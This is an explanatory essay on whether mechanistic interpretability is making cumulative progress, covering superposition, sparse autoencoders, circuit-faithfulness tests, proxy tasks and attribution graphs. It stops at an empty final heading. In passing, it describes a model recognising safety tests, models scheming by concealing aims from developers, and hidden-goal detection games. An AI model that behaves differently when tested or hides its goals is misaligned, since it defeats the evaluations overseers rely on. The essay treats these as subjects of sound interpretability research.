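# Is progress in mechanistic interpretability real or merely incremental, and how can one tell?

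## What does mechanistic interpretability try to do, and what is in dispute?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Researchers often call this reverse engineering, because they start with a finished system that nobody designed piece by piece and look for the parts and connections that produce a given behaviour. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, since a developer who could follow a model's internal computations might catch dishonesty or a hidden goal that the model's answers do not reveal. Early research focused on networks that classify images, but most now focuses on transformers, the type of network behind large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

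### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the products. It then passes on the sum, but in many networks it first sets negative sums to zero. In such a network, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the numbers 4 and 1 passes on 1; if it receives 4 and 3, the sum is −1 and it passes on 0. The number a neuron passes on is its activation for that input, and the activations of a whole layer form a list, or vector. Once training is over, the weights stay the same for every input. An automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, sets them during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit the training data.

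Anyone with the model file can read every weight and record every activation, and still have no idea why the model gave one answer and not another. A weight of 0.3 between two neurons shows that activity in the earlier one pushes the later one up, but not whether either neuron responds to cats, grammar, arithmetic or something else. Today's advanced models also have so many weights that the files storing them are measured in terabytes, as Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

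The field's founding claim is that weights become readable once one knows what they connect. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with InceptionV1, an image classifier. One family of its neurons fires for curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron for a different orientation. The weights into such a neuron from an earlier, cruder curve detector form a five-by-five grid, with the strong positive weights along the shape of the curve. In effect, these weights make the neuron fire if the earlier detector fires at each point along the arc. When Olah and colleagues set weights by hand based on this understanding, the artificial detectors behaved much like the originals.

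### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "a curve in this orientation". Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, which means a fixed pattern across the neurons of a layer, in which one neuron's activation might rise strongly while another's falls slightly. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents that feature and no others, and the curve detectors come close to this.

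Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

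The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them. A layer of two neurons is enough to show how this could work. Suppose the layer has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it contains a citation, an HTTP request (the message a browser sends to fetch a page) or Korean. Let activations be negative as well as positive, and give each feature its own direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

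- citation: (1, 0)
- HTTP request: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Korean: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neuron 1's activation now changes with all three features, so the neuron is polysemantic. When a text has several features, their patterns add. A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products, and setting the sum to zero if it is negative.

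| Features in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Citation reading | HTTP reading | Korean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP request | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Citation and HTTP request | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the other two each get a raw reading of −0.5. This is interference, and setting negative values to zero removes it. When two features are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Whether the arrangement is useful therefore depends on how often features appear together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that have any of the three have more than one, compared with 57% if each appears in half of all texts. Bricken and colleagues report that in earlier experiments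 at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, small networks learned superposition in training when the useful features were sparse, meaning rarely active.

Such sharing need not explain every polysemantic neuron, and Bricken and colleagues themselves give a case where it does not. In their example, a single on-off neuron helps to predict which of four equally likely words comes next. If it fires for only one of them, the average prediction error (in the usual logarithmic measure) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition. In October 2026 Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputing that superposition was ever the right explanation for the early image networks.

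### The main tools

If features do share neurons, an investigator needs some way to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, each f is how strongly that direction is present, and **b** is a constant offset. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any one input. A successful autoencoder for the two-neuron layer above would recover its three directions. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model. In the run they studied most closely, they decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 candidate features.

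Researchers hope that each dictionary item is one feature of the network. The training objective does not guarantee this, because it rewards only a short and accurate description of the activations. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They also looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory.

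A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. In InceptionV1, a circuit for recognising cars consists of the neurons for wheels and windows and the weights through which they excite a neuron for cars.

Researchers test a claim of this kind by ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its activation with something uninformative, and seeing how the output changes. Ablation is the usual test of an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network computes. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes work at OpenAI in which researchers replace every activation outside a proposed circuit with its average over the training data and check whether the behaviour survives.

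Researchers can use probes and steering without knowing the mechanism. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a network's activations. In a three-neuron example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, one averages the activations over many prompts about cats, gets something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), and measures how closely the activations on a new prompt point in the same direction. A close match suggests that the activations contain information about cats, but not that the network uses it. Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to change what the model does. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recounts how researchers at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 after it had become good at recognising safety tests. They took the difference between its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and on prompts about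 talking to a real user, and subtracted it.

### Complete explanation or useful partial knowledge

Ambitious interpretability aims at a complete or nearly complete account of how a network works. Gao gives two reasons for pursuing this. First, a model's behaviour can fit several explanations, for instance when the question is whether it is scheming (pursuing aims that it conceals from its developers), and knowing the mechanism could show which explanation is right. Second, someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a future model. Gao concedes that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding. One commenter on the post objected that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that if the goal shrinks to well-supported answers to particular questions, it differs little from less ambitious research.

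The less ambitious kind is pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers use whatever partial understanding helps with a concrete problem and judge the work by the result. Google DeepMind's team announced its move to this approach in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a proxy task and trying the simplest methods on it first. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward a goal nobody can yet test directly. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who do not know the goal try to discover it.

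A year later Anthropic's team reported a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms, and that it now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These changes of priority are weak evidence about how much the earlier research achieved. Nanda and colleagues do cite disappointment with ambitious work, but one of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for looking inside them more urgent.

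How much progress a single result represents also depends on the aim. Using steering to suppress a model's recognition of tests solves a practical problem for the people running them, but it explains very little about how the model recognises a test.

### The dispute

Some researchers hold that the results are accumulating toward understanding. Gao's evidence is that circuits have become much simpler since 2022, while the tests of their faithfulness have become somewhat stricter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for more interpretability research in an April 2025 essay and was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. This view concerns the direction of progress, and Gao grants that fully understanding neural networks might turn out to be impossible.

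One can also accept the findings but doubt that they are converging on anything. Nanda and colleagues see "genuine partial progress", including the discoveries that language models plan ahead without stating the plan in their output and that they have internal signals of whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. They add that these successes came from highly incomplete understanding and that near-complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach. On this view, the results are real but piecemeal, and researchers can use each one without first connecting it to the others.

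Hendrycks and Hiscott think the programme wrongly assumes that a network's behaviour comes from specific processes a human could grasp. They class neural networks with the weather and the brain as complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. They doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They object to building explanations up from neurons and circuits, but still want researchers to look inside models, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons at once and using those patterns to control models.

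Most sciences advance by small steps that can add up, so calling work "incremental" doesn't show whether progress is real. It is more useful to distinguish cumulative progress from incremental publication. Progress is cumulative when later work relies on, extends or corrects earlier results, so that researchers can explain, predict or do more than before. Incremental publication adds new examples or variants of a method without expanding those abilities.

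Two small steps show the difference between cumulative progress and incremental publication. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and the field found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Nanda and colleagues later wrote that they could not tell how low the error had to be, or what a lower error allowed anyone to conclude. Judged by reconstruction error alone, the improvement was incremental publication, whatever else it may have led to. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* a similarly small change to the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which concepts are active partway through a model's computation. The new version mostly discards groups of activations that give poor readings, and in their tests it more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. If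 that preliminary result holds, investigators can see something they previously missed, so the step counts as cumulative.

Correcting mistakes also counts as progress. Olah and colleagues modelled their opening claims about neural networks on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Dropping it did not make cell biology less cumulative. Refuting a false idea in interpretability likewise contributes to progress if it leaves researchers with a better account, but contributes much less if they simply move on to another technique.

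### Outline, 2020–2026

- March 2020: Olah and colleagues proposed features and circuits as the units for understanding neural networks.
- 2022: Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition*, on how small networks pack in more features than they have neurons.
- 2022: A study of a simple behaviour in a language model found a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words.
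- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues extracted thousands of candidate features from a one-layer language model with a sparse autoencoder.
- March 2025: Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders.
- April 2025: Amodei called for greater investment in interpretability.
- May 2025: Hendrycks and Hiscott called for less of the mechanistic kind.
- December 2025: Nanda and colleagues set out the pragmatic programme, and Gao defended the ambitious one.
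- October 2026: Cammarata argued that most neurons in modern models are understandable without any untangling.
- December 2026: Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had turned toward present-day safety work.

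## What would count as real progress?

The field has long lacked a shared way to judge explanations. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues complained that most studies used ad hoc evaluations and had no common theoretical foundations, which made progress hard to measure. Several groups have since proposed standards, but these measure different things, so a result can do well on one and badly on another.

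### Stricter tests of explanations

One of the two measures Gao proposes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* assesses feature quality. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature activates, such as "the text is in Korean", and use only that explanation to estimate how active the feature should be on each input. They then replace the real activations with these estimates and check how much worse the model performs. Progress would mean replacing more of a model's features this way with less damage to performance.

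A good score means little if the feature barely affects the output, because almost any explanation would then pass. An explanation can also score well on average while missing rare inputs. Suppose the Korean feature also fires on an unusual kind of file that makes up 0.01% of the text. Leaving this out of the explanation would hardly change the score, but a safety researcher might need to know about it.

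Gao's other measure is circuit faithfulness, or whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the strict test he has in mind. Any explanation of a network implies that certain changes inside it shouldn't matter. If, according to the explanation, one part only checks whether a number is above 3, then replacing its activation with one from any other input that gives the same result shouldn't affect the network's performance. In causal scrubbing, researchers make as many of these replacements at once as the explanation allows and see whether the network still performs as well.

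Redwood's illustration is a small network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D gives the answer "yes" if either check succeeds. Part C also feeds into D, but according to the hypothesis neither C nor the third number matters. With invented numbers, one round of the test goes as follows:

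1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7). D's answer should be yes.
2. Pick another input for which D's answer should be yes, say (8, 0, 4). Here A's check succeeds and B's fails.
3. For A, pick any input whose first number is above 3, say 6, and take the other two numbers from a random input. A now runs on (6, 7, 3).
4. For B, pick any input whose second number is 3 or lower, say 1, and again take the others at random. B runs on (9, 1, 8).
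5. Run C on a completely random input, say (0, 3, 2).
6. Feed the three resulting activations into D, and measure the error against the correct answer for the original input, (5, 6, 7).

Researchers repeat this many times and compare the average error with the original network's. If the hypothesis is right, D still receives one success and one failure, and the answer is still yes. If B also depends on the third number, its activation will be wrong in some rounds and the error will rise.

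Redwood takes replacement activations from other inputs because zeros and averages can put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. For example, a neuron that is always either 1 or −1 may average 0, a value that later layers never normally receive.

Redwood Research acknowledges that a wrong explanation can pass the test, because the test checks only which inputs each part of the network treats as equivalent. An explanation that copies the whole network would also get a perfect score, because it permits only replacements that change nothing. High faithfulness is therefore an advance only if the explanation is much simpler than the network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) addresses part of this problem. In addition to testing whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, it tests whether the behaviour is concentrated in the circuit and whether the circuit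 contains parts it doesn't need.

Averages can hide mistakes too. Researchers often report the percentage of loss recovered, where loss is the network's average error. If the loss is 0.2 for the original network, 0.7 for a baseline that destroys the relevant information, and 0.3 for the scrubbed network, the explanation recovers (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 80%. But the blog post *interpretability science* warns that errors can cancel out in a single number like this. If scrubbing changes the loss on two inputs from 0.2 each to 0 and 0.4, the score is 100%, although the network now behaves differently on both. Comparing the losses input by input would show the difference.

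Ablation can also make a component that matters in normal use look unimportant, because other components compensate when researchers remove it. Better averaging won't solve this problem, called self-repair, which a commenter on Gao's post pointed out.

According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests, and progress means passing steadily stricter ones. For example, OpenAI tested its circuits by replacing the activity of components outside the circuit with its average over training data, whereas earlier researchers had averaged only over prompts for the task. An average over one task's prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so components outside the circuit can still supply that information. An average over all the training text removes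 most of it, although Gao says that full causal scrubbing would be stricter still.

His claim about zeros is a summary rather than a published set of scores, and if every method scores zero, the scores can't show which one is closest to succeeding. Comparisons over time can also mislead if the networks change along with the tests. The OpenAI team trained new networks to have simple circuits, while the 2022 study Gao compares them with examined an existing language model. Gao admits this complicates the comparison, but guesses that his team could extend the method to existing models. Until someone does, part of the improvement may come from studying networks that are easier to interpret.

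### Proxy tasks and Goodhart's law

Google DeepMind's team wants to measure success by something other than the explanation itself. Its researchers start with a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. They then choose a proxy task, which they consider good if success on it would make them believe they were closer to that goal.

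The team adopted this standard after being disappointed with reconstruction error as a measure of sparse autoencoders. A low error with few active dictionary items is not enough. For example, a dictionary with one item for every activation vector in the data would get the best possible score, because it would reproduce each vector perfectly with a single active item, but we would learn nothing from it about how the network works.

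Proxy tasks gave the team clearer answers. It had predicted that a probe built from a few dictionary items would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because its parts would be easier to interpret. The prediction was mostly false, but the researchers learned more from this disappointing result about what sparse autoencoders can do than they would have from another reduction in reconstruction error. A proxy task need not have a practical use. Predicting the effect of removing a component also counts, provided that the behaviour matters to the North Star.

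The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The team raises this objection itself, using the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test set full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives without stating its intention. The team replies that researchers should regularly look for ways a proxy could fail to track progress toward the goal, and adjust or replace the proxy when it does.

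This is sensible advice, but the hardest part is knowing whether a proxy tracks the North Star. Researchers usually can't check this directly, because the North Star concerns models that do not exist yet. Even a carefully chosen proxy can contain a shortcut. In the hidden-goal game, the investigators had a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to instil the goal. The team notes that some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents, and doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal.

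A more direct approach would be to build networks whose mechanisms the designers already know and score interpretability methods on whether they find those mechanisms. When researchers applied standard neuroscience techniques to the 6502, a microprocessor whose workings are fully documented, they got plausible explanations that missed how the chip processes information. Without the documentation, nobody could have been sure that the explanations were wrong.

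Benchmarks that test interpretability methods against a known algorithm are hard to design. A network trained in the ordinary way may not have learned the intended algorithm, in which case the answer key is wrong. Forcing the network to learn that algorithm makes the answer key reliable, but may produce a network unlike any in real use. In much of AI research, people can quickly try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score on a trusted benchmark. Interpretability researchers cannot rely on a score alone, because a method might do well by exploiting whatever makes the benchmark artificial. Known-answer tests can expose a bad method, but a method that passes them still needs support from controls and from tests on ordinary models.

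### Falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies three general scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it to be wrong. A method is reproducible if it consistently finds the same mechanism across runs and small changes to the input. A claim is predictive if it implies something about how the model will behave in untested conditions.

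Translation into Spanish, where "the doctor" needs a grammatical gender, illustrates the standards. Suppose a model writes *el doctor*, and researchers find a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form. In a toy dataset where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to "doctor" or to "man". Only a neuron for "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Researchers who repeated the experiment on the same data would find the same neuron but still not know which one it responds to. To find out, they need an input for which the two explanations imply different results, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor.

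In May 2026 Lee and colleagues used these standards to rate four families of methods. Only one, sparse autoencoders, is specific to mechanistic interpretability. Concept bottleneck models are networks that predict using concepts labelled by experts, and attention methods show which parts of the input a model weights most heavily.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
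| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's features depend on the data used to train it. In one case, researchers used chat-style text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

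The table records expert judgements about whole families of methods, so it can't show whether a particular finding is sound. The same autoencoder might yield a vague label for one feature and a precise claim about the effect of removing another. Trivial claims can also meet all three standards. "This neuron is more active on long texts" might be testable, repeatable and correct about new texts without explaining anything interesting.

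*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Under this definition, correctly predicting a failure on inputs that nobody had thought to test would be strong evidence of progress. Reproducing outputs that researchers already had would be much weaker evidence, because anyone can find out what a model does on a particular input by running it.

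### Usefulness and scope

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues judge research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. Under their 2026 checklist, researchers should choose a specific problem, identify who could act on the findings, and propose a concrete action. Where possible, they should carry out the action themselves on realistic models and data. The action should beat standard alternatives such as prompting or further training, work in other settings, and leave the model's unrelated abilities intact. Much of the field would have trouble meeting these criteria. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

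An action can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong, so two contrasting assessments of the editing method ROME could both be correct. ROME edits a language model's weights to change a fact the model has stored. Orgad and colleagues include it among work that combines a precise action with demonstrated usefulness. Sharkey and colleagues cite two critiques of it as a sign that the field has not yet found the right components to intervene on.

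The checklist could also undervalue discoveries that take years to become useful. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. According to Orgad and colleagues, research on them directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. At the time, a reviewer looking for an immediate application could have missed the discovery's value. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary and want actionability to be a common yardstick rather than a condition for every paper.

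Sharkey and colleagues distinguish several directions in which methods can improve. Researchers can get better at dividing a network into parts or at describing what each part does. They can cover more of the network, or more of the tasks it performs. They can also study how mechanisms form during training, not only the finished model. Practical tasks require very different amounts of understanding. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour might require only a rough description of a few components on a narrow range of inputs, while mathematically proving that the model will never behave in a certain way might require understanding it across the full range of inputs.

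This scheme makes it easier to say what a result has improved. A more accurate autoencoder, for instance, may divide activations more precisely without making the parts any easier to describe. But the scheme has no units, so it cannot show whether a large gain in one respect makes up for no gain in the others.

### Kuhn, Lakatos and explanatory virtues

Some philosophers of science have tried to judge progress across a whole field rather than result by result. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. This "normal science" progresses by solving the puzzles that the paradigm supplies. Findings that the paradigm can't explain, called anomalies, accumulate until the field enters a crisis and a new paradigm eventually replaces the old one. Before a field has a paradigm, in Kuhn's view, research is little more than mostly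 random fact-gathering. Daniel Tan applied this idea to interpretability in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), arguing that experiments such as swapping activations reveal little without a better framework for interpreting them.

Lee Sharkey argues instead, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience. He describes a first wave of research, from about 2012 to 2021, that documented understandable structure in networks until polysemantic neurons caused a crisis. A second wave responded with superposition and sparse autoencoders, but in his account it was also in crisis by 2025. Its anomalies include that "feature" has no satisfactory definition and that features often split into narrower ones when researchers train a larger autoencoder.

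By Kuhn's standard, improving sparse autoencoders was normal science. Even the crisis could be a sign of progress, since exposing the anomalies took years of detailed work. But a paradigm also determines which puzzles researchers consider worth solving, so a community could keep solving its own puzzles for a long time without getting closer to explaining how networks work. The diagnosis is also debatable. Sharkey calls his argument "vague and handwavy" and accepts that the field could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as part of machine learning. He also helped develop parameter decomposition, the method he suggests might lead to a third wave.

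Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, offered a test that depends less on what a community regards as a puzzle. He described a research programme as a core of assumptions that scientists protect by adjusting other assumptions. He called a programme progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

Early sparse autoencoders, for example, suffered from shrinkage, meaning that the penalty for using many features also made the autoencoder underestimate how strongly each feature was present. Researchers changed the design to correct this. Lakatos would regard the change as a repair if it only removes the error, but as progressive if the corrected strengths also let researchers predict something about the network that they would otherwise have missed.

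One could apply the same test to parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. Sharkey expects it to avoid splitting features because the parts must add up to the original weights. Avoiding this would remove a known anomaly, but to be progressive in Lakatos's sense the method would also have to produce correct new predictions. It is hard to decide how long to wait for them, because a programme that looks degenerate can recover. Lakatos's test is therefore more useful for judging old research than for deciding what to fund now.

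Philosophers also compare explanations by their virtues, such as accuracy, precision, simplicity and the ability to unify apparently separate facts. Unification matters here because a researcher could publish ten circuits for ten behaviours, each passing its own faithfulness test, without noticing that one mechanism produces all ten behaviours. Finding the shared mechanism would be an advance even if the faithfulness scores stayed the same. But the virtues can conflict. Leaving out rare cases makes an explanation simpler but less accurate, and researchers have no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. The Alignment Research Center has proposed surprise accounting as a way to measure both on a single scale.

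### One imagined result

These criteria can lead to very different conclusions about the same finding. Suppose researchers study a language model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. They find an eight-component circuit that detects words such as "not" and reverses the model's assessment, so that "not good" counts as negative.

| Criterion | Imagined finding | An advance? |
|---|---|---|
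| Circuit faithfulness | The circuit recovers 95% of the loss on reviews containing "not" | Yes |
| Feature quality | Simulating the "negation" feature from its explanation cuts accuracy from 94% to 81% | Partly |
| Proxy task for detecting scheming | The circuit doesn't help | No |
| Falsifiability | Removing the circuit could have left the behaviour intact, but it didn't | Yes |
| Reproducibility | A second run of the method finds a different circuit that scores equally well | No |
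| Prediction | The researchers expect the model to misread "not only good but cheap" as negative, and it does | Yes |
| Actionability | Editing the circuit fixes the error, but so does an extra sentence in the prompt | No |
| Scope | The researchers understand a few components on a narrow range of inputs | Slightly |
| Kuhn | The circuit solves a puzzle that the field recognises | Yes |
| Lakatos | The account leads to a new prediction that comes true | Yes |
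| Unification | The circuit explains only one behaviour | No |

The researchers could report a faithful circuit and a confirmed prediction, a critic could reply that another circuit fits just as well and that a sentence in the prompt achieves the same result, and both would be right. Repeating the experiments with more reviews would not settle the disagreement, because part of it is about what the research is for. A company that only wants its reviews sorted correctly has gained nothing, but someone who wants to know whether circuits can reveal failures that ordinary testing misses has some encouraging evidence.

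That evidence is strongest on prediction, because the researchers committed to an answer before running the model. But someone who knows English might guess, without seeing the circuit, that "not only" would cause trouble. To test whether the circuit helped, the researchers could show other people only the model's past outputs, ask them to list its likely mistakes, and see whether "not only" appears on their lists.

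## Do later results build on earlier ones?

The longest line of work in mechanistic interpretability runs from the InceptionV1 circuits of 2020 to the attribution graphs Anthropic published in 2025. Chris Olah helped write the papers on both, and his colleagues did most of the work in between, so if later results build on earlier ones anywhere in this field, they should here. In October 2026 Cammarata, who also helped write the 2020 work, argued that this line of research went in the wrong direction almost at the start.

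### From InceptionV1 to Claude 3 Sonnet

The 2020 work gave later researchers a procedure, which was to interpret each neuron and then read the weights between neurons as an algorithm. It also left them with the problem of polysemantic neurons, which researchers already knew hindered this kind of analysis, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). Olah and colleagues had one circuit that seemed to explain where such neurons came from. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread across neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later layers could retrieve it, and they used this example to introduce the idea of superposition.

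*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) took up the explanation and left InceptionV1 behind. Its authors built tiny networks and chose the features themselves. Each network received a list of invented features **x**, squeezed it into a shorter list **h**, and tried to rebuild the original:

**h** = W**x**, and then **x′** = relu(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

Here W is a grid of weights, Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, **b** is a list of constants, and relu sets negative numbers to zero. The researchers controlled how often each feature appeared and examined the W that training produced. The network represented only the most important features when features were nearly always present, but when they were rare, it represented more features than there were numbers in **h**. With five rare features and only two numbers in **h**, the features' directions formed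 a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each neighbour. A negative constant in **b** can cancel this false reading. The experiments showed that training can produce superposition, but they didn't show that InceptionV1's car circuit was an example of it, and nobody in this line of work went back to check.

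In 2023 Bricken and colleagues started from the hypothesis and got somewhat encouraging results with a sparse autoencoder for a one-layer language model. A human rater scored how well they could interpret each neuron and each feature found by the autoencoder, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. This work added a way to apply the theory to a language model, but it left out image networks and most of the tracing from one feature to the next, since a one-layer model has little to trace.

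*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied nearly the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model's responses described the model itself as the bridge. The 2024 result depended on the smaller 2023 study, which supplied the method that the researchers scaled up.

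But this work moved even further from explaining mechanisms. Templeton and colleagues analysed activations at a single point about halfway through the model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Finding a bridge feature there doesn't explain which earlier computations produced it or what later layers do with it. Little remained of the original ambition to read an algorithm out of the weights.

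In the same year, however, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to that network's early layers. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors for orientations that the known neurons had left uncovered, and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. A technique developed for language models thus filled a gap in the 2020 findings, as one would hope in a cumulative field.

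### Attribution graphs

Two Anthropic papers from March 2025 returned to studying the connections between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes a method for tracing them, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both start from a limitation of sparse autoencoders, which describe activations at one point in a model but not how those activations produce the next set.

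A transformer alternates attention, which moves information between words, with blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process the information at each word. The researchers trained a transcoder, a second network that receives what an MLP block receives and learns to produce what the block produces, using a few items at a time from a large dictionary. Theirs was "cross-layer", meaning that one feature could contribute to the outputs of several later blocks as well as its own. They then analysed a prompt as follows:

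1. Swap the MLP blocks for the transcoder. The result is the replacement model, which computes with dictionary features where the original used neurons.
2. Run the prompt through the original model and record where its attention looked. Fix the replacement model's attention to match.
3. Add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original block's output, so that the replacement model gives exactly the same answer on this prompt.
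4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer. With attention fixed, this is simple multiplication: a feature with activation 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
5. Remove the features and connections that contribute little, and draw what remains as a graph.
6. Return to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features in the graph, and see whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

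In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Step 4 is recognisably the 2020 procedure, with dictionary features in place of neurons. The 2025 papers therefore combined both halves of the earlier work, the interest in connections and the dictionaries, and applied them to a model people actually used. This is the best evidence in the sequence that later results build on earlier ones. Other groups have also used the method. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by Goodfire researchers, tried it on a mechanism they already understood.

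Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even in the successful cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They were unusually candid in reporting this, but the estimate depends on their own judgment of what counted as insight, so a later team would find it hard to prove that it had done better.

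The corrections in step 3 also hide many of the replacement model's errors. Without them, and without the borrowed attention, the best replacement model for a smaller 18-layer network chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. So on a given prompt, part of the answer may come from corrections that nobody can interpret. The method also can't explain the original model's attention patterns, because step 2 copies them. An attribution graph describes only one prompt, whereas a circuit in InceptionV1 was a claim about how the network handles images in general.

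### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

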